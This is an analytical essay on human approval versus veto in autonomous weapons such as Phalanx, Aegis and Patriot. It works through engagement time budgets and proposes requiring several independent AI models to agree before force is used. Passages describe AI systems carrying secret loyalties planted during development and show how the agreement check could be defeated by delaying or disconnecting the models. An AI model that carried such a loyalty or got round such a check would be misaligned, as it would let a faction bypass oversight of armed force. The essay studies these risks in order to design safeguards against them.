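# Speed and Human Approval in Autonomous Weapons: Lessons for Requiring AI Models to Agree Before Force Is Used

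## Approval, veto and required agreement: the basic terms

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. Since 1980 the US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects a ship from missiles and aircraft at close range. The gun has an automatic mode for attacks with more threats than its operator can track. The mode exists because an incoming missile may arrive before a person can look at a screen, decide and press a button. Armed forces have made the same argument about speed for other weapons, while campaigners and many governments have urged a standard they call meaningful human control.

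A more recent idea, a concurrence rule, would also require several separately built AI models, or a set number of them, to agree before an automated force could fire. It is meant to stop a small group from using automated forces for its own ends. But it would add a step between detecting a target and shooting at it, and militaries have argued for decades that they do not have time for such steps.

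### Three places for the person

The usual vocabulary comes from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle in which a machine senses, acts and senses again. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues against the term, points to its use in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. For weapons, *Losing Humanity* (2012), a call for a ban by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, set out three categories. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

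The word "command" doesn't specify whether a person has approved each target. A captain who orders a drone to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley has given a command but hasn't approved any particular tank. It is more useful to apply a stricter reading, under which a person is in the loop only if the weapon cannot fire at a target until that person approves that target.

The Phalanx can illustrate all three. Suppose its radar picks up an object closing on the ship. With a person in the loop, the gun tracks the object and waits, and it fires if the operator approves that shot. With a person on the loop, the gun engages everything that meets preset criteria while the operator watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, the gun does exactly the same, except that nobody is at the console, or nobody there could break off the engagement before it was over. The switch from direct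 human control to automatic mode is ordinary practice, according to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The third case is hypothetical, but it needs no new hardware. A faster missile or a distracted operator would be enough. Human Rights Watch allowed for this by counting as "fully autonomous" those weapons whose human supervision is so limited that they are out of the loop in effect. (The Pentagon's own directive has different names for these things; its counterpart to the on-the-loop weapon, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) points out, is the "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".)

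### What happens when nobody answers

Suppose the operator sends no signal, perhaps because the link has failed, or because the operator is looking at another screen or is still undecided when the last useful moment for a shot passes. The gun holds fire if it needs approval, but fires if the operator has only a veto. The difference between approval and veto is the weapon's default on silence, meaning what it does when neither arrives in time.

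Approval and veto give the same results when the operator answers in time, since an operator who would approve a shot would also not veto it. The results differ when the operator doesn't answer in time. Suppose an operator has perfect judgement but answers in time for only nine objects in ten. Under approval, the gun fails to engage one real missile in ten. Under a veto, it fires on one in ten of the airliners that it has mistaken for missiles. Both fractions grow as the time available shrinks. If no answer ever arrives in time, the gun that needs approval never fires, while the gun subject to a veto fires at everything that meets its criteria, as it would with no operator.

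Time pressure therefore affects the two rules differently. When approval takes too long, ships are visibly hit, which gives commanders a reason to drop the requirement. With a veto, the operator still sits at the console and the button still works, but time pressure makes the veto ineffective without anyone changing the rule.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the distinction by causal role instead of position around a loop. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this contribution constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output whenever nobody outside it intervenes, but that person could intervene to prevent, modify or override the output. They call this role corrective and compare the person to a switch. Parasuraman,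 Sheridan and Wickens's influential scale of automation (2000) puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that this makes a difference in kind look like a difference in degree.

Their definitions settle some awkward cases. An officer who routinely signs off every engagement is still in the loop, because nothing happens without the signature. If the officer instead watches closely and lets every shot go, the officer is on the loop. The watching has no effect on those shots, but the officer would have stopped a bad one. Some machines, such as a car's emergency brake, act too fast for anyone to correct them in the moment, but a person can still set the thresholds beforehand and revise them after seeing how the machine behaves. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory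 control and class it as a form of being on the loop, which is a wider use of the phrase than Human Rights Watch's. The preset criteria of a Phalanx in automatic mode would plausibly count as anticipatory control, but they don't let anyone stop a particular shot, and the default on silence concerns particular shots.

### Objections to the loop

DiNapoli wants the US Defense Department to abandon loop language, partly because it sets no minimum standard for the quality of human involvement. A person who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on is as much in the loop as one who has studied the target. His example is the Army's C-RAM, a gun system that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An operator has only a small window in which to certify the target, and DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that the person "just presses the button".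 Some writers conclude that such a person is really out of the loop.

This objection is right about the quality of oversight. Baum and Laux concede that someone who must click "approve" for every decision but does so without judgement provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better. But this does not make the choice between requiring approval and allowing a veto unimportant. We can tell from the C-RAM's design whether the gun fires if the operator does nothing, but not whether the operator is thoughtful.

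DiNapoli also complains that a person's place depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the traffic ahead, is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping the distance. Baum and Laux accept the point, and the remedy is to name the decision. An operator who puts the Phalanx into automatic mode is a gate for the change of mode and at best a switch for each shot that follows. An official could therefore truthfully say that a human is in the loop even when the gun fires without anyone approving the target.

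Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, argues that loop language implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. He imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI-guided seeker. A commander authorises force, an operator launches the missile, the missile finds its target, and nobody can overrule it after launch. In his account, the same is already true of today's radar-guided missiles. He prefers to speak of human judgement before the use of force, and of a person who is responsible for it. This seems correct as a description of existing weapons. But it moves the point of human approval back to the launch, or to the commander's authorisation, and establishes who is answerable afterwards. It leaves open how much shooting one authorisation may cover, and what a weapon should do when it expects an answer and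 none comes.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, as a way of making a system sound safe without disclosing what the human does. They want designers to specify, among other things, whether the machine acts unless halted or needs a positive instruction to act.

An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the final yes or no comes too late, because algorithms may by then have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. This objection applies whatever the decision is called. It would also apply to AI models that had to vote on a strike, because some other system would have framed the question they were answering.

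### A rule that several models must agree

The main fear behind the concurrence rule is that a leader could use force without relying on people who might refuse, rather than that a machine will mistake an airliner for a missile. *Losing Humanity* warned that robots could let a dictator crack down on the population without fear that the troops would turn on him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a more general argument. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replace those people might obey one leader without question, or might have a secret loyalty that someone planted during development. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives an example of such refusal from South Korea in 2024, where various commanders refused orders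 during a constitutional crisis.

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes, among other remedies, that several people should approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, that a court might veto unlawful orders, and that militaries should buy from several providers so that subverting one would not be enough for a coup. It also suggests that AI systems from rival projects could monitor each other, but it does not propose that models vote on each shot. The concurrence rule combines these ideas and applies them to the use of force itself, so that no single model, vendor or faction could direct automated forces alone.

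In the simplest form of the rule, a person or a system requests the use of force, and models from different developers each receive the request and the evidence and answer yes or no. The weapon stays locked unless enough of them answer yes. Agreement is then a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, except that models control it. It can be used alongside a commander's order or a person's approval of the target. The developers have to be separate in more than name. Forethought notes that if all the providers relied on AI from a single project to build their systems, that project might subvert them all. Agreement also proves little if the models tend to make the same mistakes, which can be measured.

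The number of models that must agree affects both how easily an attacker can release force and how easily legitimate force can be blocked. If all three of a system's models must approve, an attacker has to subvert all three to release force, but any one of them can block it. If two of the three must approve, it takes two to release force and two to block it. In general, where *k* of *n* models must agree, *k* corrupted models can release force and *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent it. Requiring unanimity therefore gives the most protection against a coup but the least against a breakdown. It also gives every vendor power over the armed forces. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), written against the background of a public conflict over military uses of commercial models, warns that a supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what a military is able to do.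 Under unanimity, one such withdrawal would lock the weapon. Unanimity is also slower because the system must wait for the last model to answer, whereas a two-of-three decision can be settled by the first two answers if they agree.

Disagreement between models is easier to handle than a missing answer. Under a unanimity rule, a single no holds fire, and under a two-of-three rule, the majority decides. If a model has not answered when time runs out, the designer must again choose a default for silence. The rule remains a gate if a missing answer counts as a no, but becomes a veto if it counts as a yes. Someone who wants the force to fire could then delay the models or cut their connection instead of corrupting them. A designer could also drop the silent model and let the others decide, but if two models were silent, the third would decide alone, which the rule exists to prevent. Referring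 the case to a person brings back the problem of human approval, with less time left.

It also matters whether the models must agree to each shot or to a broader order. If they must agree to every shot, they have to decide within the flight time of a missile. They might have minutes or hours to consider an order, such as one to send armed drones into a capital city, and orders of that sort are closer to what Forethought fears. The drawback, as with the Phalanx, is that a single approval would cover many shots that no model had examined.

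Senior officers have openly asked to replace human approval before each action with a human power to stop it. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded the air defence of North America, told a Senate committee that the United States had to move from a "human in the loop" towards a "human on the loop" so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance". He would still have left key areas that call for ethical decisions to people. Those who want safeguards against coups share this concern about speed. Forethought concedes that some of its proposed rules may slow adoption. It takes that drawback seriously because a democracy has to survive foreign competition, and it prefers safeguards that do not significantly erode capability.

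The demand for speed could weaken a concurrence rule in the same order, turning required agreement into a veto and then into no check at all, though whether it would is an open question. At first, the weapon would hold fire unless the models agreed. After an attack in which their answers came too late, silence might be counted as consent, at least for defence and in emergencies. If the time allowed for objecting then became shorter than the time the models need to answer, they could never object in time.

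## How many seconds an engagement leaves for approval

Whether a person can approve a shot in time depends on how far away the defender detects the threat, how fast it travels and how long the defender's equipment takes to respond. The time budget is the seconds left for a decision after subtracting the time the equipment needs. A standard example is the sea-skimming missile, which flies a few metres above the water so that the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until late in its flight.

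### The arithmetic for one missile

The defence has to hit the missile somewhere between the range at which the radar detects it and a minimum range, inside which an interceptor has no room to steer and the wreckage may strike the ship anyway. Dividing that distance by the missile's speed gives the time the missile takes to cross it. The radar needs part of this time to establish a track, and the interceptor needs part of it to fly out. The rest is available for approval:

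Time budget = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ threat speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

A radar can detect a sea-skimming missile no farther away than the radar horizon. That distance in kilometres is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres, which allows for the slight bending of radar waves in air. For a radar at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, the horizon is about 27.6 km. This example assumes a minimum range of 2 km and 12 seconds of machine time, with 8 for tracking and 4 for the interceptor's launch and flight. A missile flying at 290 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 88 seconds to cross the remaining 25.6 km, which leaves about 76 seconds for approval. A missile flying at 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, takes 30 seconds, which leaves about 18.

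These round numbers are close to official ones. The faster missile would hit the ship 32 seconds after crossing the horizon, and a U.S. Navy budget document gives less than 30 seconds between the first chance to detect a supersonic sea-skimmer and its impact. In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), engineers at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped design the Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, put the horizon at about 10 nautical miles and the missile's speed at half a nautical mile per second, so it arrives in 20 seconds. Since a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, they conclude that a person cannot be in the loop. With the minimum range and machine time assumed above, their missile would leave about 6 seconds for approval.

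Crews sometimes decide faster than that. The destroyer USS Carney spent months in 2023 and 2024 defending ships in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Her commander said in Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024) that an entire encounter with an anti-ship ballistic missile lasted nine to 20 seconds. According to CBS News, four American warships there shot down more than a dozen such missiles, though crews often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what weapon. But these crews were expecting attacks, and a crew on a quiet patrol might well be slower.

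The defender and the attacker can both change the time available for approval. Boord and Hoffman point out in *Missile Defense Problem* that quadrupling a radar's height roughly doubles the distance to its horizon. In the example, a radar at 80 m would detect the missile at 46 km, leaving about 40 seconds to approve a shot at the fast one. Few ships could carry a radar that high, but a ship can use data from another ship's sensors. The attacker can jam the radar, shape the missile to reflect less of its signal, or make it fly faster. Boord and Hoffman calculate that during a 10-second delay, a missile at the speed of sound comes 3.4 km closer, and one at three times that speed comes more than 10 km closer. Commanders' decisions can also use up time. In a fictional engagement that opens Whitely's *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (2001), restrictive rules of engagement, meant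 to avoid provoking a fight, shrink the space in which the ships can defend themselves.

### When several missiles arrive together

If several missiles cross the horizon at once, the computer tracks them all in parallel, but a single operator approves the shots one at a time.

| | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | 76 s | 18 s |
| Shots approved in time at 5 s each | 15 | 3 |
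| Shots approved in time at 15 s each | 5 | 1 |

An operator who must approve each shot runs out of time when the number of missiles multiplied by the time per decision exceeds the time available. An operator facing one fast missile could take three times the assumed 5 seconds and still answer in time, but if four arrive together, the last gets through even at 5 seconds per decision. Because the attacker chooses how many to send, saturation is a more general threat to approval of each shot than reaction time alone, although in Prengaman and colleagues' case a single missile is already too fast.

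A second operator would double the numbers in the table, if the two could divide the targets without confusion. One operator could also approve a whole group, such as everything approaching from the north, but would then no longer be approving each shot.

The total number of missiles matters less than how closely they follow one another. Boord and Hoffman distinguish a simultaneous raid, in which the missiles arrive together from different directions, from a stream raid, in which they follow the same path at intervals. An operator who needs 5 seconds per approval can keep up indefinitely with a stream of missiles 10 seconds apart. According to Task & Purpose, the Carney faced twelve drones and two cruise missiles over 10 hours in one Houthi attack. That is one every 43 minutes on average, although some may have come close together.

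The operator isn't always the slowest part of the defence. Launchers usually fire one missile at a time, and in Boord and Hoffman's example the second shot follows 5 seconds after the first. At that rate, removing the operator would add exactly one shot, because the launcher could start 5 seconds earlier but couldn't fire any faster. If the launcher could fire every second, removing the operator would raise the number of shots at fast missiles from 3 to 19. Anyone who wants to drop approval to gain speed therefore has to show that the rest of the system is faster than the operator.

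Approval well before the last useful moment leaves time to engage each missile more than once, which makes stopping a whole raid more likely. If one engagement stops a missile with probability *p*, then *m* independent engagements stop it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, and the chance of stopping all *n* missiles in a raid is that figure raised to the power *n*. With four missiles and a *p* of 0.8, the ship stops the whole raid 41% of the time if it engages each missile once, and 97% of the time if it engages each three times. Prengaman and colleagues conclude that a ship typically needs the capacity for three engagements per missile. A decision that uses all the available time leaves room for only one. But a single approval can cover several shots, and the sample engagement rules from Prengaman and colleagues authorise two missiles at a time.

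Removing the operator does not save all the time the operator would have used. Prengaman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic fire risks a false engagement with little or no time to intervene. They describe a standard under which the system may wrongly recommend that an operator fire once in a classified number of hours, but may wrongly launch a missile by itself only a hundredth as often. To meet the stricter limit, the system has to collect more radar detections before it fires, which takes time. Officers can select a more sensitive setting when they expect a difficult attack, but they accept more false engagements in return.

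### Four claims about speed

People who argue against human approval often conflate four claims: that people react too slowly, that there are too many targets, that an enemy may cut the link to the operator, and that a rival who drops approval will win. Each claim needs different evidence, and a remedy for one problem may not help with another.

People react too slowly to some threats but not to others, as the gap between 6 and 76 seconds shows. Even when there is enough time, people may not use it. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with Exocet missiles. By Station HYPO's timeline, the crew had about two minutes between the first launch and impact, but a lookout's report of an incoming missile never reached the officer directing the ship's defence. The attack is at least as good evidence that warnings have to reach the person who can act on them as it is for Whitely's conclusion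 that ships need an instant response.

If there are too many targets, faster reactions help only up to a point, and a defender may do better by adding operators or sensors, or by approving targets in groups. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, report that research into drone swarms aims partly at overwhelming automatic defences. Removing the operator would therefore not end the danger of saturation.

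The claim about the communications link applies to remote operators, not to an operator aboard the ship that fires. Altmann and Sauer describe delays of up to a few seconds between a remote operator and a weapon, which should count toward the time allowed for approval. They also describe jamming and hijacking, which are separate problems from delay. When a drone has lost contact for an hour, there may be plenty of time for a decision, but no operator can be reached to make it. A faster operator would not help, so the designer has to choose what the drone does by default when it receives no reply.

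### The rival who drops approval

The claim about rivals depends on relative speed. Neither side is at a disadvantage if both wait for human approval, but if one stops waiting, it can act several times while the other is still deciding, and the slower side has to follow or accept defeat. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, making this argument with some reluctance in March 2016. He said the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events moved faster than human reactions, but that it might face a competitor more willing to delegate and would then have to decide how to compete. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez quotes another remark, in which Work asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines decided badly but faster.

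An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) restates the argument for current AI. When a person makes the decision, the whole cycle runs at human speed, so human review can be both a safeguard and a "structural disadvantage". A reviewer who has no time to check anything still adds delay but is no longer a safeguard. The article's best evidence comes from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first observed exploitation fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026. This evidence applies to weapons only by analogy, and the author limits the argument to a specific class of decisions and admits that lethal force is the harder case.

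The missile example doesn't support the claim about rivals. A missile at 850 m/s takes 32 seconds to arrive from the horizon whether a general or an algorithm launched it, so the defender has the same time to respond. A rival's faster decisions matter only if the two sides respond to each other repeatedly and decisions take up a large share of each exchange. Air combat between drones would probably meet both conditions, but in a bombing raid that takes hours to plan and fly, saving a minute on approval would hardly change when the bombs fell.

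Critics mostly accept that the pressure exists but deny that giving way to it makes anyone safer. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked at the Pentagon and later wrote *Army of None*, fears what he calls a flash war. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares it to the flash crashes of financial markets, in which trading programs interact too fast for people to intervene. In a Foreign Policy article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), he adds that battlefields lack the circuit breakers regulators have installed in markets.

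Altmann and Sauer, both members of a group that campaigns for robot arms control, describe how such a war could start. In a political crisis, two sides deploy swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. A glint of sunlight that one side's software mistakes for a rocket flame could set off an exchange. Nobody could have tested the interaction beforehand, since neither side has the other's software. During the Cold War, early-warning systems also gave false alarms of nuclear attack, but officers had 10 minutes to several hours to check them, and they held back.

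No flash war has happened, so this too rests on analogy. One of Altmann and Sauer's examples is from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon up to $23.7 million. But changing a price costs nothing, whereas drones have to cross a distance and eventually run out of ammunition, which would slow an accidental war. Altmann and Sauer also say the mechanism would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons. The worry seems most serious where forces are already within range of each other and a first strike could disarm one side.

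In GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk based on his research, Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, considered how higher speed and reduced human control might affect arms races and deterrence. NTI's *Risky Business* records his point that fighting at machine speed can mean losing faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) found only early evidence about how militaries will bring AI into nuclear systems. He notes that militaries are often cautious about new capabilities, and argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear strike have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. On that view, the race for speed is not inevitable, because it depends on how secure the competitors feel.

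The arms-race argument and the escalation objection can both be correct. Each side may do better by dropping approval whatever the other does, while both would be safer if neither did. The objection is therefore a stronger reason for rivals to agree to keep approval than for one of them to keep it alone. But Altmann and Sauer concede that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside, and that a state could change the software within minutes of an inspection. A government that kept human approval could not easily confirm that its rival had done the same. It would still have a selfish reason for caution, since weapons that act too fast for anyone to stop may also destroy its own forces.

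### A person who only starts the process

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel writing in The Cove, an Australian Army website, would give up both human approval and human veto in time-critical fights. He argues that even an operator who just accepts the machine's recommendation slows the response, and that one who watches for mistakes will often intervene too late. He also rejects the phrase "human out of the loop", because people design the weapon, set the conditions under which it may fire, and activate it. He calls this "human-starts-the-loop" and wants armed forces to focus on those earlier decisions. For example, a ship in the crowded Persian Gulf should have different settings from one far out in the Pacific, and operators need training in when to switch a weapon to autonomous operation and back.

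This follows from the arithmetic when the time budget is close to zero. But several of Hammes's examples have little to do with seconds. The Captor mine, which the United States fielded in 1979, could wait on the seabed for weeks and release a torpedo when its sensors detected a suitable submarine. The Israeli Harpy drone hunts for targets in an area that its users chose before launch. These weapons act alone because no operator is in contact with them, so they illustrate the claim about the link but don't show that an operator in contact would be too slow.

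Hammes accepts the main objection, that many uses of force are not time-critical. In the drone strikes of his day, operators had minutes to hours to decide, and he considers human approval of each strike the only acceptable arrangement there. The Cipher Brief article likewise says that people should make most defence decisions. Neither source counts how many attacks leave that much time. Ten minutes would be enough for one carefully considered decision, or for 120 approvals at 5 seconds each.

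It is hard to keep an exception for urgent defence from spreading. Hammes doubts that anyone can draw the line by calling a weapon defensive. He asks why using a missile to destroy an aircraft 100 miles away counts as defence, but using an autonomous weapon to destroy the same aircraft at its home airfield counts as an attack. One answer is that the aircraft at its airfield is not about to hit anything, so there is usually time to ask a person first.

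## Automatic modes in deployed air defences

Three widely used American air defences, the Phalanx gun, Aegis and Patriot, have had automatic modes for decades, so armed forces have long had to decide when a weapon may fire without approval of each shot. Aegis is the combat system that directs the longer-range missiles of the US Navy's destroyers and cruisers. Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles.

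Computers have long done much of the work that precedes a shot. In 1956 the Navy began developing a computer system to run the air defence of its task forces. The armed forces later automated tracking, identification, the ranking of threats and the timing of fire (CNAS, 2021). An operator who approves a shot is therefore usually judging an object that a computer has found and often also labelled and ranked.

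### What each mode leaves to the operator

Phalanx has the simplest arrangement. Its radar searches for objects, and its computer assesses which are threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether they have been destroyed. According to the U.S. Navy, no other deployed close-in weapon can do all of this by itself. In manual mode, an operator fires the gun from a control panel after the computer recommends firing. In automatic mode, the operator can only override the system.

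*Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, also describes control stations on the newest version that let operators look at a target before engaging it. That version can shoot at small boats, helicopters and drones as well as missiles. Looking first is more useful with these other targets, since a fishing boat can resemble an attacking one, while very little resembles a missile skimming the waves towards a ship. The Army's C-RAM uses the same gun on land, where an operator certifies the target before the gun fires, probably because friendly aircraft often fly near a base.

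Patriot has separate modes for identification and engagement. A 1987 U.S. Army manual lists automatic and manual modes for identification, and automatic and semi-automatic modes for engagement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains how they work. In manual identification, the operator labels each object on the radar as friendly, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should recognise. In automatic identification, the computer assigns the label from the same evidence. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer ranks the threats and the operator must authorise each shot. In automatic engagement, the computer fires unless the operator stops it. If identification is automatic and engagement is semi-automatic, a crew can therefore approve every shot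 without helping to decide whether the target is hostile.

Aegis has many more settings. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew uses "doctrine statements", rules for objects that meet stated conditions, to control how the computer handles these targets. Under some of these rules, the computer sends out the coded query, assigns identities or clears false detections such as weather from the screen. Others govern firing, which has four settings that Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None*.

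| System and setting | What the operator does for each shot | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Fires after the computer recommends it | Holds fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | May break off the engagement | Fires |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Authorises the engagement | Holds fire |
| Patriot, automatic | May halt the engagement | Fires |
| Aegis, manual | Directs the engagement step by step | Holds fire |
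| Aegis, Semi-Auto | Decides after the computer has prepared the shot | Holds fire |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Takes one positive action after more automated preparation | Holds fire |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | May halt the engagement | Fires, if the firing key is on |

Scharre watched a crew demonstrate the Aegis settings in a simulator, against one target at a time. The crew launched a missile in well under a minute in manual mode, in less than half that time in Semi-Auto, and within a few seconds in Auto-Special. Semi-Auto therefore saved more time than all the further automation, including the removal of approval. In Semi-Auto the computer works out how to hit the target, but a person still approves the launch. This was a calm demonstration, though, and with many targets at once the seconds spent on each approval would add up.

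The crew also kept more control in Auto-Special than its name suggests. No weapon on the ship can fire until someone inserts a key and turns it. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch, turned the key only when the target was on the screen and turned it back as soon as the missile had gone. Used this way, the key makes firing in Auto-Special depend on human approval. If the officer leaves it on, as a crew under heavy attack presumably would, the crew has only a veto. In a final demonstration, the crew used that veto after launch by destroying the simulated missile in flight.

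A Navy training slide, FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a similar combination. A commander may set the fire control system to engage automatically, but sailors still have to act before any weapon can fire. Whether a ship fires when no one intervenes therefore depends on the position of its switches as well as the mode of its computer.

### From single shots to written criteria

By the time a captain turns on Auto-Special, people have already made most of the decision about a shot. Months before a deployment, a group of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the region and the likely threats and drafts the doctrine statements, which the captain then approves. One statement might permit automatic fire at anything that approaches from a certain direction, below a certain height and above a certain speed. Another might require a person's approval to fire at aircraft. When the ship reaches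 its station, the crew activates the statements with the firing key off to see whether any local traffic would trigger a launch.

Only the captain, or a tactical action officer with the captain's written delegation, may activate these statements for real. Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with none active. He kept one group of statements ready to turn on with a single button in case of a mass attack.

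Reaction time was only part of Galluch's reason for having that button. He thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. But a watch has only ten or twelve people, who might also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats when missiles arrive from several directions. These other duties can overwhelm a crew well before the number of missiles does. "You want the man in the loop as much as possible," he said, until the crew is overwhelmed.

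People can thus make decisions about an Aegis shot months ahead, when officers write the criteria; shortly beforehand, when the captain activates them; or in the last seconds, when someone turns a key or intervenes. The early decisions allow time for debate and testing that nobody has during an attack. But the people making them cannot see the particular object that will later meet the criteria, so the soundness of their approval depends on how well they predict what will fly past the ship.

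Patriot crews in 2003 had much less say. They chose among a handful of modes whose rules designers had set years earlier. The people choosing were also less experienced. Galluch had served for eighteen years, and on three other Aegis ships, before he commanded his own. The officer who made the decision in the first of Patriot's friendly-fire accidents that year was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. CSET concludes that the Navy organised itself to favour human decisions and the Army to favour automated ones, although both Aegis and Patriot crews have made fatal mistakes.

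### How automatic fire became Patriot's default

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains that engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting ballistic missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Once someone authorised Safeguard to begin, the computer fought most of the battle. That was reasonable where almost anything on the radar would be a warhead, but Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley and his colleagues found its rules too rigid for ambiguous cases.

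During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that intercepting them was too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accidents, and the Army left the war confident in the system. CSET notes that by 2002 the Army's manual made automatic engagement the default, on the ground that a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision.

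In 18 years, the automatic mode went from forbidden to normal. The need for speed justified the mode against ballistic missiles, but the crews who relied on it also had to deal with aircraft, which usually leave more time to respond. Hawley opposed this change in the early 1990s and is not a neutral witness, but the Army's manual confirms that the automatic mode became normal.

After the first accident in 2003, commanders tried to restore human approval without leaving automatic mode. They kept the launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. This safeguard resembled the firing key on an Aegis ship, except that crews had improvised it during the war. It failed when an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without meaning to authorise a shot.

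The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence, so crews needed specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came in that campaign, so the consequences of the delay remained unknown. The restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

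*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American AI policy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Patriot partly supports this, since its crews could never rewrite the rules as Aegis crews do. But the Army and the Air Force moved the point of approval several times while the basic choice between the two modes stayed the same. Commanders may later decide not to use an approval step that the designer provided.

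### Automatic fire in the Red Sea

The largest recent test of naval air defence began in late 2023, when the Houthis started attacking ships in the Red Sea. By January 2025 American naval and air forces had shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones. The Navy fired about 240 air-defence missiles in the campaign. There appears to be no public count of how many of those missiles were fired in an automatic mode, or of how often crews kept human approval when they could have let the system fire without it.

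The Navy has disclosed little about even the best-known engagement. At about 11:30 pm on 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile. The official notice from CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East, did not mention which weapon the ship used. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, by Lendon for CNN, reported that it was a Phalanx, used for the first time in the conflict. The missile had come within about a mile of the ship. American destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

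One of the Houthis' cruise missiles flies at an estimated 1,100 km/h, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). At that speed, it would reach the ship in 42 seconds from eight miles away and in 5 seconds from one mile away. Five seconds is hardly enough for a considered decision, but the gun may not have been in automatic mode, because the operator could have approved its recommendation while the missile was farther out. An official would not tell the press why the ship had used Phalanx instead of its longer-range weapons, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Horowitz includes the Red Sea in Phalanx's record of safe use when discussing its automatic mode, but doesn't say which mode the gun was in during any particular engagement.

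Other accounts suggest that people decided on many of the shots. When the Houthis fired four ballistic missiles at the destroyer USS Stockdale, the ship intercepted three, and the crew let the fourth go because it had veered off course. In late 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly fighters, and the Navy blamed failures of training and teamwork, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. These accounts are weak evidence of how often people approved shots. A computer programmed to ignore missiles that veer off course would also have let the Stockdale's fourth missile go, and officers who talk to reporters may prefer stories about people.

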